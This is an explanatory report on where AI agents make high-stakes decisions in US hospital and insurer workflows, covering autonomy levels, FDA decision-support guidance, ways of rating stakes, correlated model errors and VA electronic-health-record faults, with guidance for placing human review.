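# Finding the high-stakes decisions AI agents make in health care, and deciding where to add human review

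## AI agents in clinical and financial workflows

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by planning, using tools and observing the results until it finishes, stops or hands over to a person. Hospitals and health insurers in the United States have begun to give agents work that clerks, nurses and doctors used to do, such as booking appointments, asking an insurer to approve a treatment, or preparing a claim for payment. Much of this work is routine, but some of it determines whether a patient gets a scan this week or next month, and who pays for a hospital stay. Hospitals and insurers that want to use agents therefore need to know where the software will make such decisions, and which of them a person should check.

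### How an agent differs from a risk score or a chatbot

Hospitals had AI long before they had agents, and most of it made predictions. TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR-integrated predictive AI spikes* quotes federal officials, who define predictive AI as statistical analysis and machine learning that classify or produce a risk score. A typical example is a score that estimates an inpatient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A nurse or doctor sees the score and decides what to do. A chatbot produces text instead of a score, but a person still decides whether to act on it.

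An agent also carries out the action. Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, illustrate the difference with a referral for a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel. A generative assistant might draft a message inviting the patient to make an appointment. An agent could find the patient who qualifies, check that the necessary details are there, contact them, propose free times, book the appointment and send the preparation instructions, with no person involved unless the agent flags something.

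The loop becomes visible when a step goes wrong. If the patient replies that none of the slots will do, the agent searches the calendar again and offers other dates. But the patient might also mention taking a blood thinner, which can make the procedure riskier. A well-designed agent would then stop and pass the case to a nurse, which is called escalation, while a badly designed one would book a slot and send the standard instructions. Both agents would have completed the same kind of loop, and the calendar would not show that the second one had missed the risk.

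Agents vary in how much freedom they have, and a system that can only book colonoscopies from a fixed list of slots is still an agent. In a review of clinical agents, Ardic (2026) describes human oversight as a safeguard for deployment, not part of the technology itself. A hospital that buys an agent therefore does not automatically get oversight with it, and someone has to design that oversight.

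### One patient, two workflows

A workflow is the sequence of steps, people and systems that takes a case from start to finish. A hospital stay starts two at once, one clinical and one financial. Suppose a 74-year-old woman falls at home and breaks her hip. She has a Medicare Advantage plan, so a private insurer runs her federal coverage for older people.

When a patient arrives at the emergency department with an injured hip, a triage nurse judges how urgently she needs care. A physician examines her and orders an X-ray and blood tests through the electronic health record (EHR), the system where staff keep patients' charts and place orders. A technologist takes the image, a radiologist reads it, and the results go into her chart. A surgeon repairs the hip and prescribes pain relief and a blood thinner. Before nurses give her these drugs, a pharmacist checks them against the ones she already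 takes. A few days later a case manager, usually a nurse or social worker, looks for a place in a rehabilitation facility and orders a wheelchair. A physician then signs the discharge.

Meanwhile, hospital staff work on the revenue cycle, a provider's financial workflow from checking insurance through coding and claims to collecting payment. A registration clerk first checks eligibility, which means whether the patient's policy is active and what it covers. The hospital gives emergency treatment without waiting for the insurer's permission, but in this example the rehabilitation stay needs prior authorization, an approval the provider must get from the insurer before treatment for the insurer to pay. Hospital staff collect the notes and send the request. At the insurer, nurses compare the notes with the plan's criteria, and a physician reviewer typically takes the cases likely to be refused.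 Their work is part of utilization management, the insurer's review of whether care is medically necessary and covered.

After discharge, a medical coder translates the chart into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures, and a biller sends the insurer a claim for payment. The insurer pays or denies the claim. After a denial, a specialist at the hospital decides whether to appeal and assembles the clinical evidence. The hospital bills the patient for any share she owes. Respondents to a survey for McKinsey's *Healthcare revenue cycle management at a strategic turning point* wrote off an average of 2.63% of net patient service revenue because of clinical denials.

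Clinical and financial workflows overlap at many points. The patient is well enough to leave but cannot while her rehabilitation request waits in the insurer's queue. Ordering her wheelchair can cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. A researcher interviewed for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari et al., 2026) described how a wheelchair order passes between nurses, doctors and administrators, with a form at each handoff. The order involves insurance verification, equipment availability, discharge planning and documentation in several systems. An agent that only fills in the forms leaves most of that work to staff.

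### What hospitals and insurers have deployed

The best figures on AI in American hospitals come from Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. They analyzed responses from 2,203 hospitals to an American Hospital Association survey conducted between April and October 2025, weighted to represent the country. They found that 81% of hospitals used some AI and 77% used generative AI, the kind that produces text. They compare the 77% with 32% a year earlier, but the 2024 figure seems to have covered only generative AI built into the electronic health record. The 2025 share for that narrower category was 61%, so it is fairer to say that use roughly doubled.

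Several of the uses in the survey match steps in the hip patient's stay.

| Step | Reported use of AI | Share of hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatient care | Predicting patients' risks or health trajectories | 70% |
| Treatment orders | Recommending treatments | 41% |
| Clinical notes | Writing the note from a recording of the visit | 73% |
| Discharge | Generating discharge summaries | 34% |
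| Prior authorization | Generating authorization requests | 30% |
| Coding | Generating or suggesting billing codes from the chart | 45% |
| Billing | Simplifying or automating billing procedures | 53% |

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, over 80% of the 1,692 respondents said they used AI at work, mostly for documentation and summaries. The physicians answered the survey in January and February 2026.

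None of this shows how many hospitals use agents. The hospital survey had no questions about agents or about whether a person checks the output. A hospital that "generates prior authorizations" with AI may have a clerk read every draft or may have no one check them.

The surveys that do ask about agents are weaker, and they disagree. Microsoft, which sells agents, reports in *Assessing healthcare's agentic AI readiness* that among executives at American provider organizations, 43% were piloting or testing agents, 3% had them in live workflows, and a third had no plans to explore them within one to two years. Bruno, Fera and colleagues, of the consultancy Deloitte, surveyed 100 technology executives in September 2025, half from large health systems and half from health plans. They found that 61% were building or implementing agents or had merely secured a budget for them. The 3% is closer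 to what patients would have encountered at the time, but it is about a year old and probably too low now. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* covers a market research survey of 120 health systems, in which use of at least one AI application rose from 59% in 2025 to 75% in 2026.

Only a handful of cases show organizations letting agents act without human review, rather than just using them. The clearest is MUSC Health in Charleston, South Carolina. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Prior authorizations, patient check-ins*, its agents were completing 40% of prior authorizations without human involvement by March 2025, and work that often took about 30 minutes took about one. In the American Medical Association's *Why the end could be near for prior-authorization faxes*, an executive at another health system says more than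 82% of its prior authorizations are fully automated, though the system may use fixed rules rather than an agent. Both figures come from the health systems themselves. In both cases, the software handles the provider's request, and the insurer still decides whether to approve it.

Seattle Children's Hospital's tool searches the hospital's own treatment guidelines and suggests the next test or the correct dose. Clinicians remain responsible for every care decision and must sign off on the tool's output (Wicklund, 2025, *AI Can Diagnose, Prescribe, and Decide. Is it Time to Replace Clinicians?*). Agents are technically capable of much more. Roberts and Kowalczyk cite MIRA, an agent that took histories, ordered and interpreted tests, and drew up treatment plans inside a simulated electronic health record. Its developers called for real-world validation and safety review before such a system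 is used on patients.

### The gap between the label and the deployment

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues studied how much autonomy these systems have by interviewing 20 people in the United States who build, install or use AI in health care. They held the interviews, which lasted 45 to 60 minutes each, between August and December 2025 and coded the transcripts for recurring themes. They mainly found that vendors market agents as capable of autonomous clinical reasoning, while hospitals run them as assistants under close supervision. One clinical AI researcher described current systems as "0% autonomous". Another participant said that an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, implants that treat movement disorders, cut the clinician's time from fifteen minutes to five, though the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect.

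The participants did not agree on what an agent is. Developers spoke of planning, memory and tool use, while people closer to patients meant something more modest, such as automating a workflow with fixed steps. A professor of medicine joked that people promised agents would do in 2025 what language models could not do in 2024, and then promised "agentic systems" would do in 2026 what agents could not do in 2025.

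Leaders can rely fairly heavily on the finding about the marketing gap, since people in very different jobs described the same thing. The claim of near-total human oversight needs more caution. The sample leaned toward academic centers and technical people and included few hospital administrators, and the researchers relied on participants' accounts without observing any workflows. MUSC Health's agents were already completing authorizations on their own before the first interview. By late 2026 there were clinical exceptions too, notably state-approved pilots in Utah in which software renews or issues certain prescriptions. The oversight finding holds best for clinical work in 2025 and less well for the back office, where several participants said developers were concentrating because they thought the stakes were lower.

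A buyer can tell almost nothing from the word "agent" in a contract about how much the software will decide. One hospital can set up a product so that a nurse approves each action, while another can let the same product act without anyone's approval.

### Why a leader has to choose where people review

A safe policy of having a person check everything can use up most of the time an AI agent saves. In prior authorization, for example, the average practice handles 39 requests a week, which take nearly 13 hours, or about 20 minutes each (AJMC, 2025). If an agent took over and a staff member spent 15 minutes on each request reopening the chart and rereading the insurer's criteria, the practice would still spend almost ten hours a week and would also have to pay for the software. A one-minute glance at each request would be much faster, but it may not catch much.

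Hospitals have had this problem with earlier technology. In *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI*, McHugh and Higley (2026) borrow the term "translation debt" for cases where executives believe they have automated a task, but the work comes back as exception handling, reconciliation and oversight.

Agents still fail at many long administrative tasks, so checking nothing would let serious mistakes through. If one request in twenty contained a serious mistake (an invented rate, for illustration), the same practice would send out about two bad requests a week, or a hundred a year. Roberts and Kowalczyk ask who is responsible for a denial that arrives a week after a request nobody read, and whether the care team hears of it in time to act. The hip patient would spend that week in a hospital bed.

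Some leaders would struggle to apply either policy because they do not know which AI tools and agents their organizations are running. Nearly three-quarters of health-care organizations at least sometimes deploy AI tools or agents without formal IT approval, according to a security vendor's survey covered in *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026). Under half of health systems have a dedicated data environment for testing AI, though 93% deploy it, according to *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026).

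Human review has to be selective, and health systems have started choosing where to apply it. In *AI Agents as the GLP-1s of the Health System?*, the consultancy and law firm Manatt describes an April 2026 conference where leaders reported scrutinizing patient-facing and clinical tools more closely than back-office ones. They said that treating every tool alike creates bottlenecks without a matching reduction in risk. Manatt also acknowledges that people are not particularly good at constant vigilance, which is another reason not to spread reviewers thinly over everything.

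Sorting by department is a sensible start, but a leader also has to sort the individual decisions inside each workflow, because one department's decisions can differ widely in their stakes. The request for the hip patient's rehabilitation stay is back-office work, yet it determines when she leaves the hospital and where she goes. The same agent may also send reminders about her follow-up appointment, where errors are usually easy to correct even though the work is patient-facing.

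## What an autonomous decision point is

An autonomous decision point is a step where software decides which of several outcomes a case gets, without a person authorizing that case first. A case is one patient, one request or one claim. Leaders need to know which of an agent's steps are decisions before they can sort those decisions by their stakes. An agent that requests the hip patient's rehabilitation stay might take thirty steps, most of them looking things up and filling in forms.

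A decision point is autonomous if it meets two conditions. First, more than one outcome is possible, and a different output from the software would have changed what happened to the case. Second, nobody gives case-specific authorization before the action takes effect. Case-specific authorization is a person's informed approval of a particular action for a particular patient or claim. A hospital policy that lets an agent book colonoscopies does not qualify, because the managers who approved it knew nothing about the individual patients the agent would book.

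Utah officials have written an unusually exact account of what an informed yes requires. Under a draft bill that the state's AI policy office posted on November 24, 2026, a licensed provider has to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and must have the authority to change or reject it. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) lists five arrangements that do not count as meaningful review under the draft:

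- spot checks, where the provider looks at only some of the outputs
- a review that takes place once the patient already has the output
- a purely technical check, for instance that the software worked or that no field is blank
- approval by default, where the output takes effect if no clinician steps in
- a review by someone whose workload, schedule or lack of information makes it impossible to judge each output properly

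The draft covers only clinical AI, and the office is still asking for feedback on it. But nothing in the list is specific to medicine, so it applies equally well to a biller who approves claims.

### What does not count

A prediction, such as a sepsis score, becomes part of an autonomous decision point only when software, rather than a person, decides what to do about it. For example, if a hospital connects the score to its paging system so that any score above 0.7 summons the rapid response team, the software decides whether the team comes.

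Unlike a prediction, a recommendation names an action, such as starting a blood thinner. It has no effect until a clinician follows it.

A mechanical step, such as copying the hip patient's insurance number into a form, is not a decision point because it has only one correct result. The agent can still get the number wrong, and the insurer may then reject the claim, but ordinary error checks can deal with that. A program that applies a fixed rule, such as rejecting every claim filed after a deadline, does have a decision point, because it determines what happens to each claim and nobody authorizes the individual rejections. This decision point is easy to inspect, since anyone can read the rule.

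The last exclusion is any action that a person has confirmed. If the surgeon reads an order for a blood thinner that software drafted, considers whether it suits the patient and signs it, the surgeon has made the decision.

### Five levels, from informing to managing

Several arrangements lie between software that only informs and software that acts alone. Liu and Liu (2026) sort them into five levels, A0 to A4, in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. This viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* presents an argument and doesn't report an experiment. It is about clinical software, but the levels also fit billing because they depend mainly on who may carry out an action and whether a person authorized it for that case. The examples below are illustrations based on the hip patient's stay.

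| Level | What the software does | Clinical example | Financial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Presents information | Shows her kidney function and current drugs | Shows the insurer's criteria for a rehabilitation stay |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends an action | Suggests a blood thinner and a dose | Suggests billing codes from her chart |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that a person then releases | Drafts the blood thinner order for the surgeon to sign | Fills in the authorization request for a clerk to submit |
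| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts alone within set limits | Orders routine blood counts after surgery under a protocol | Submits the authorization request itself |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages a case over time and adjusts its own course | Changes her drugs from day to day as she recovers | Pursues payment through denial and appeal, changing its approach after each reply |

Real systems already exist at most of these levels. The guideline tool at Seattle Children's Hospital, which suggests a next test or a dose, is at A1. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for leaders of academic medical centers, mentions a tool from the records vendor Epic that can query clinical data and fill in order sets (bundles of orders for one condition) ahead of time. This tool is at A2 if a clinician reads and signs the orders. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence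 in Care Delivery* describes the clearest clinical case of A3, a Utah pilot that began in January 2026 and lets software from the company Doctronic legally issue routine refills for patients with chronic conditions. MUSC Health's agents are also at A3 when they complete authorization requests on their own. Examples of A4 are harder to find outside simulations.

Two of the boundaries between levels matter most. Liu and Liu call the boundary between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary, because from A2 on the software prepares actions that are ready to carry out. A doctor who likes an A1 suggestion still has to open the order screen, pick the drug and enter the dose, and may notice a problem while doing it. At A2 the software has already done those steps, so the doctor can agree with one click, although disagreeing takes as much thought as before. This is a good reason to require, as Liu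 and Liu do, that a person give explicit, informed authorization for each case before release.

The boundary between A2 and A3 is the delegation boundary, where software begins to act without anyone authorizing the particular case at the time. Other writers put the main division in the same place. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* separates drafting an order set for a clinician's approval from placing the order, and *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* identifies the move from advice to delegated execution as the critical transition. The Utah draft separates "assistive" systems from two classes that act before any meaningful review. Some of this agreement probably comes from people reading the same literature, but it still suggests that the boundary is not arbitrary.

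### Why a product has no level

Liu and Liu assign a level to each pair of task and action within the workflow where an organization runs it. For example, the task might be "patient messages" and the action "send a reply". Rating each pair matters because a single product often does several things. According to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, AI tools for managing clinicians' inboxes route messages, draft replies and, in some configurations, send them. Routing without review is A3 because it determines who sees a message. Drafting is A2 if a nurse reads and sends the reply. The workflow matters too, because two hospitals may buy the same software and only one may switch on automatic sending.

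A single task in one hospital can have two levels of autonomy. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm that acts alone for some patients and only supports the clinician for the rest. If software sorts patients into those two groups, the sorting is also a decision point.

It is therefore better to ask a vendor which actions its agent can take without anyone's approval, and in which cases. Asking what level of autonomy the agent has will not produce a useful answer. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* uses similar reasoning when it splits a workflow into units such as summarization, medication review and triage, and gives each unit its own tier.

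Simpler schemes can hide the steps that matter. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical imaging agents, uses three levels of autonomy. In assisted operation, a clinician confirms every decision. In cooperative operation, the agent breaks up the task and calls tools, but a clinician reviews its output before any clinical action. A fully autonomous agent runs a whole workflow, from checking image quality to scheduling follow-up, and calls on a person only for exceptions. A refill agent fits none of these levels, because it acts without review but handles only one task. Agents could therefore be deciding many individual cases alone, even though Zhu and colleagues conclude that no current system fully reaches the top level.

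Levels A0 to A4 mostly describe who carries out the action, so they can miss decisions that happen earlier. An older engineering scheme, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), helps with this by separating four functions that a machine can take over, each to a different degree: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the rehabilitation request, these would be collecting the notes, comparing them with the insurer's criteria, deciding what to ask for and submitting the form. A hospital can have a person submit the form and still have software do nearly everything that determines what that person sees.

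### Decisions that are easy to miss

Some decision points do not look like actions, and some come with a human approval that does not amount to much.

**An order with "approve" as the default.** Suppose an agent queues a blood test for the hip patient, and the order goes through at six in the morning unless someone cancels it. This is a decision point because the test happens even if the surgeon never opens the queue and so has authorized nothing. Under the Utah draft, this arrangement does not count as meaningful review. Parasuraman and colleagues' scale of automation also distinguishes software that acts once a person approves from software that gives a person limited time to veto. If "approve" were only the highlighted button and the order waited until someone pressed it, a surgeon who read the order before pressing would have confirmed it, which is A2.

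**A ranking that determines who is seen first** can be a decision point, even though it carries out nothing and so looks like A1 at most. Suppose an agent ranks forty referrals for a clinic that can see twenty-five patients this week. If the staff simply work down the list, the ranking is a decision point because it determines which fifteen people wait, and no one has approved any of those waits. It would not be one if a nurse read all forty referrals and set the order, using the ranking as a suggestion. If the clinic could see everyone the same day, the ranking would still determine the order, but very little would depend on it.

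An agent makes a decision when it does not escalate a case to a person. The badly designed colonoscopy agent booked a slot for a patient who had mentioned taking a blood thinner, but its more important decision was not to send the case to a nurse. This counts as a decision point because the agent could have done so, and a nurse cannot authorize the handling of a case they don't know about. An agent makes this choice on every case, including the ones it handles well. Even if a vendor promises that people will handle the exceptions, the software still decides which cases are exceptions.

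Monitoring works the same way. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a roadmap for kidney care, lists watching laboratory values and identifying missing tests among the low-risk tasks an agent may carry out automatically. These tasks may well be low-risk while staff also look at the results. Once nobody else does, the agent closes a case each time it passes over an abnormal result.

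**An agent that chooses which records to attach.** The hip patient's chart holds forty documents, and the agent attaches six to her rehabilitation request. It includes the surgeon's note but leaves out the physical therapist's, which says she cannot yet climb the stairs to her bedroom. A clerk reads the six, finds nothing wrong and submits them. Because the clerk never saw the other thirty-four, no one has reviewed the agent's selection. That selection is an autonomous decision point, and in this case it could lead to a denial. It would not be autonomous if the clerk could see what the agent had left out and had enough time and training to judge whether it mattered. If the insurer required a fixed list of documents and the agent only fetched them, the step would be mechanical.

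A supervisor who approves a batch of drafted claims authorizes only the claims they have read. Suppose a supervisor opens a screen of a hundred claims and clicks "approve all". Even ten minutes spent on the batch would come to six seconds per claim, which is not enough to open a chart, so each claim still goes out on the software's decision. Reading ten of the hundred would give some evidence of the agent's general quality but would authorize only those ten. If the supervisor had read all hundred during the afternoon and then released them with one click, they would have authorized every one.

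### The FDA's test of independent review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, draws a related line. Federal law exempts some decision support software from device regulation, and in guidance from January 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, FDA (2026) explains which software qualifies. It has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as the tracing from a heart monitor.
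2. It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single lab result.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

To meet the criterion on independent review, FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses, how the algorithm works and how well it performed in validation studies. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing data. Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. FDA also says that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.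 FDA includes in this bias cases where a clinician fails to act because the software did not prompt them.

A list of treatment options for kidney failure can qualify for the exemption if the software shows the guidelines behind it and how the patient's data match them. A sepsis alarm does not qualify, nor does a ranked list of depression treatments if the doctor cannot see the full studies behind the ranking. The boundary is not always clear. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that FDA moved its limit on urgent decisions from one criterion to another without clarifying which decisions count as time-critical.

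FDA's criterion and the idea of an informed yes both depend on whether a person is really making the decision. The criterion concerns a recommendation and the professional who receives it, but when an agent renews a prescription alone, no professional receives anything. The agent might log a flawless explanation, and still nobody would have had the chance to refuse. Such an agent would not qualify for the exemption, since it replaces a clinician's judgment. A hospital can learn something about the agent's regulatory status from this, but not where to put a reviewer. Roberts and Kowalczyk similarly complain that most current rules, including this guidance, still describe software whose output an expert weighs.

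The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. The depression list fails FDA's criterion, but a psychiatrist who knows the drugs and the patient can still choose one from it and give an informed yes to that prescription. An informed yes requires understanding the action and the patient, but not always the software. FDA also accepts prioritized lists of treatment options as decision support, but those lists rank choices for one patient, and the clinician can see them all. When an agent ranks the patients in a clinic's queue, the clinician may not see the ones at the bottom. Agents that code claims fall outside the guidance because they do not advise on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.

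An August 2026 discussion paper by FDA staff on generative AI devices comes closer to addressing software that acts, though it proposes no policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a scale that runs from non-directive output, through action-directing output and action under a clinician's supervision, to full autonomy. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a cardiovascular risk score is non-directive, while output that urges someone to seek emergency care is action-directing, even if it adds "talk to your doctor."

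The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects that the line between non-directive and action-directing output "is not self-evident" and asks for objective criteria and worked examples. The criticism is fair, since the line depends on how strongly the text pushes its reader. It is usually easier to establish whether someone approved an order before it went out, because the hospital can look that up, though finding out whether the approval was informed is harder.

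### Design and practice on a busy ward

One objection to the levels is that they describe a system's design, not what happens on the ward. An agent that drafts orders for a doctor to sign is at A2 by design, but a resident covering forty patients at three in the morning may sign the drafts without reading them. FDA's account of automation bias gives some reason to expect this. The label could make things worse, because a safety committee that sees "human-confirmed execution" in a document may assume that it has a safeguard and not look for another.

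The objection is right about labels that someone assigns once from a vendor's manual. But Liu and Liu classify an action within the workflow where people use it, and their A2 requires informed authorization. If the resident does not read the orders, the ward is running at A3, without the limits and testing that the hospital would presumably have required if it had meant to delegate. The Utah draft leads to the same conclusion, because under it a review does not count if the reviewer has too many outputs to check or too little time.

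A step can therefore be at A2 on a quiet afternoon and at A3 overnight. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* treats an agent's authority as changing while the agent runs, with separate states for delegated execution, restricted execution, recommendation only and human control. A hospital could apply this by turning off one-click approval whenever a resident has too many patients, so that the agent goes back to making suggestions. If the hospital cannot do that, it should classify the step by how it runs overnight.

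This way of classifying takes more work because someone has to observe how staff approve things. People may also disagree about when an approval is too quick to be informed. Liu and Liu call for independent tests of whether different people would assign the same level to the same system. In the meantime, a hospital could have two people classify each step separately and discuss any differences. For borderline cases, they could ask the reviewer what would have led them to reject the last few items they approved. A reviewer who cannot answer was probably not giving informed approval, and the hospital should treat the step as an autonomous decision point.

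## What makes a decision high-stakes

The stakes of a decision are how much harm it could do if the agent got it wrong. A leader should separately estimate how often the agent gets it wrong. Stakes depend on five properties, and many decisions rate high on some and low on others. The examples below are illustrative.

| Property | What it measures | Clinical example | Financial example |
|---|---|---|---|
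| Severity | The worst credible harm to one case | A tenfold overdose of a blood thinner could cause a fatal bleed | A wrong eligibility check could leave a patient owing for a whole hospital stay |
| Reversibility | Whether someone can undo the effect, and until when | Staff can move a misbooked scan but cannot take back an injected drug | A biller can correct a claim until the insurer's deadline, but usually not afterward |
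| Time to discovery | How long the error would go unnoticed | A nurse spots a missing dose within hours, but a missing referral can stay hidden for months | An insurer rejects an invalid policy number within days, but simply pays a claim that is too low |
| Scale | How many cases the same fault reaches | An agent misreads one laboratory's units and passes over all its abnormal results | An agent leaves the same code off every hip repair |
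| Openness to challenge | Whether the affected person can learn of the decision and contest it | A patient ranked low in a referral queue never hears of the ranking | A denial letter explains how to appeal, but no letter goes to a patient whom software never considers for a discount |

Scale depends partly on time to discovery. The number of cases a fault reaches is roughly the number of errors per day times the total number of days it takes to notice and fix the fault. If an agent mishandles ten messages a day, and staff need one day to notice and one to fix it, the fault reaches 20 patients. If they need 100 days to notice, it reaches about 1,000.

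### A scale for severity

Hospitals already have scales for grading harm to patients. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, uses four levels. The health column below condenses the definitions in the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Safety Assessment Code (SAC) Matrix*, and the other two columns extend the levels to money.

| Level | Harm to the patient's health | Financial harm to the patient | Financial harm to the organization |
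|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or major permanent loss of function | Loss of coverage during a serious illness, or bankruptcy | A loss or penalty that closes a service |
| Major | Permanent lessening of function, disfigurement, or a need for surgery | A debt in collections, or treatment given up because of its cost | More than $100,000 |
| Moderate | A longer stay or a higher level of care | A wrong bill that the patient pays and must claim back | $10,000 to $100,000 |
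| Minor | No longer stay or higher level of care | A wrong bill that one phone call corrects | Less than $10,000 |

The dollar limits are the VA's limits for damage to equipment and buildings, and a large health system may want higher ones. The column on patients' finances is a proposal. It describes consequences instead of sums because a $2,000 bill harms some households far more than others. Some payment decisions also affect care, as denials by insurers' algorithms can. These decisions need a rating in both the health and money columns, and the higher rating counts. The table omits the VA's rule of raising the rating when more than three patients need longer stays, because this report treats scale as a separate property.

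An agent that has not gone live has not harmed anyone yet, so its errors have to be graded by the harm they could cause. VA staff grade close calls this way, by the most likely "worst case". The *Safety assessment code matrix* from the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, gives the example of a suicide attempt that staff interrupt, which counts as catastrophic even if the patient is unhurt.

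Once an agent is running, a hospital can grade its actual errors with the index from NCC MERP (2022), a national council on medication errors. The index has nine categories, from A (circumstances that could cause an error) to I (an error that may have contributed to a death). Category B covers errors that did not reach the patient, but a note in the index excludes errors of omission, so the hospital cannot use this category when an agent fails to order a drug.

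### Why severity alone misleads

Suppose an agent drafts the hip patient's blood thinner order at ten times the right dose. The error could kill her, but a pharmacist checks the order four minutes later and corrects it. Meanwhile, a billing agent wrongly adds $40 to each of 20,000 patients' bills. Each error is minor and few patients will call about it, but together they lose $800,000. A leader who considered only severity would add a second reviewer to the drug order and add no review to the bills. The drug order still needs the pharmacist's check, although pharmacists sometimes miss errors.

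What happens after an error matters as much as the error itself. *From model failure to system harm* points out that staff may recognize and correct a false positive, or the false positive may lead to scans, a biopsy and treatment. *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, a study of an AI tool that screens colon biopsies, adds that a higher error rate may be clinically acceptable where the surrounding system has enough protection. This holds only while the protection is in place, so if the hospital later removes the pharmacist's check, the stakes of the agent's drafting go up even though the agent has not changed.

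### Why software repeats its errors

An agent applies the same model, instructions and data connections to every case, so if some feature of a case causes an error, it will probably cause errors in similar cases. Clinicians' errors vary more from person to person and from day to day, and one doctor's fatigue does not usually affect a doctor in another clinic. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a survey of 6,695 physicians in which those with burnout or fatigue were more likely to report a major error, and other research showing that clinicians give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently.

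Whether errors are independent or share a cause matters even when the average error rate is the same. If an agent handles 20,000 cases with independent errors at a rate of 1%, the total will usually fall between 170 and 230. If all 20,000 cases instead depend on one component that has a 1% chance of being faulty, there will probably be no errors, but there is a 1% chance that all 20,000 will be wrong. Both arrangements average 200 errors, but a hospital can plan for the first far more easily. Real agents fall in between, because a fault usually affects only the cases that share some feature, such as one laboratory's units. A pilot that includes no such cases will not reveal the fault.

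People can also all make the same error, for example when a whole department follows an outdated protocol. Some of an agent's errors vary from case to case, since language models can give different answers to the same input. The argument about repeated errors is strongest for faults in configuration and data connections, which repeat exactly.

A second AI model from another company may not catch the first model's mistakes, because models tend to make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

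Medical evidence is a little more reassuring. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared the 100 cases on which each model did worst and found a low average overlap of 0.24, where 1 would mean identical lists. Even so, two models shared nearly 40 of their 100 worst cases on average. A second model should catch some of the first one's errors, but a hospital should not count on it as an independent check.

Shared errors can also cross organizations. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can look best to each organization that uses it and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of that model's ranking. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3%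 if the rankings had been independent. If rehabilitation facilities used similar models to screen referrals, the hip patient could likewise be refused everywhere, and the refusals would look like independent judgments.

### Three faults at the VA

The VA's move to a new electronic health record produced three well-documented faults. In each case, software determined what happened to patients without anyone authorizing it, though none involved an AI agent.

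**Missed follow-up.** In October 2020, a VA hospital in Spokane, Washington, began using a new electronic health record. If a clinician picked a location that the software could not match to an order, the order appeared on screen to have gone through but went to a queue that staff did not know existed. More than 11,000 orders had gone there by June 2021, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022). VA reviewers identified 149 cases of harm: 2 major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. The VA's deputy secretary objected that about 77% of the orders were for radiology and had been filled. The Inspector General kept them in the count because staff had to deal with each one.

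A typical lost order is a mild error, since reviewers found harm in fewer than 2 of every 100, but lost orders rate badly on the other properties. Nobody gets an alert about an appointment that was never scheduled, and patients may not know that a clinician ordered one. Besides rating the fault's severity, the VA rated it "frequently occurring" and "very difficult to detect", according to the Inspector General's summary, which GovForum (2025) reposted. The fault also continued after staff noticed it. They reported lost orders four days after the launch, but clinicians got no on-screen warning until February 2022, and investigators still found 522 orders in the queue one morning that June.

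A wrong allergy entry in a patient's chart is high-stakes because other decisions rely on it. The entry is easy to correct, but correcting it does not undo a dose of the wrong drug that the patient has already taken. VA hospitals still on the old record system check new prescriptions against a shared database of patients' drugs and allergies. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) describes how the new system sent that database wrong drug identifiers and missing, duplicate or incorrect allergy information.

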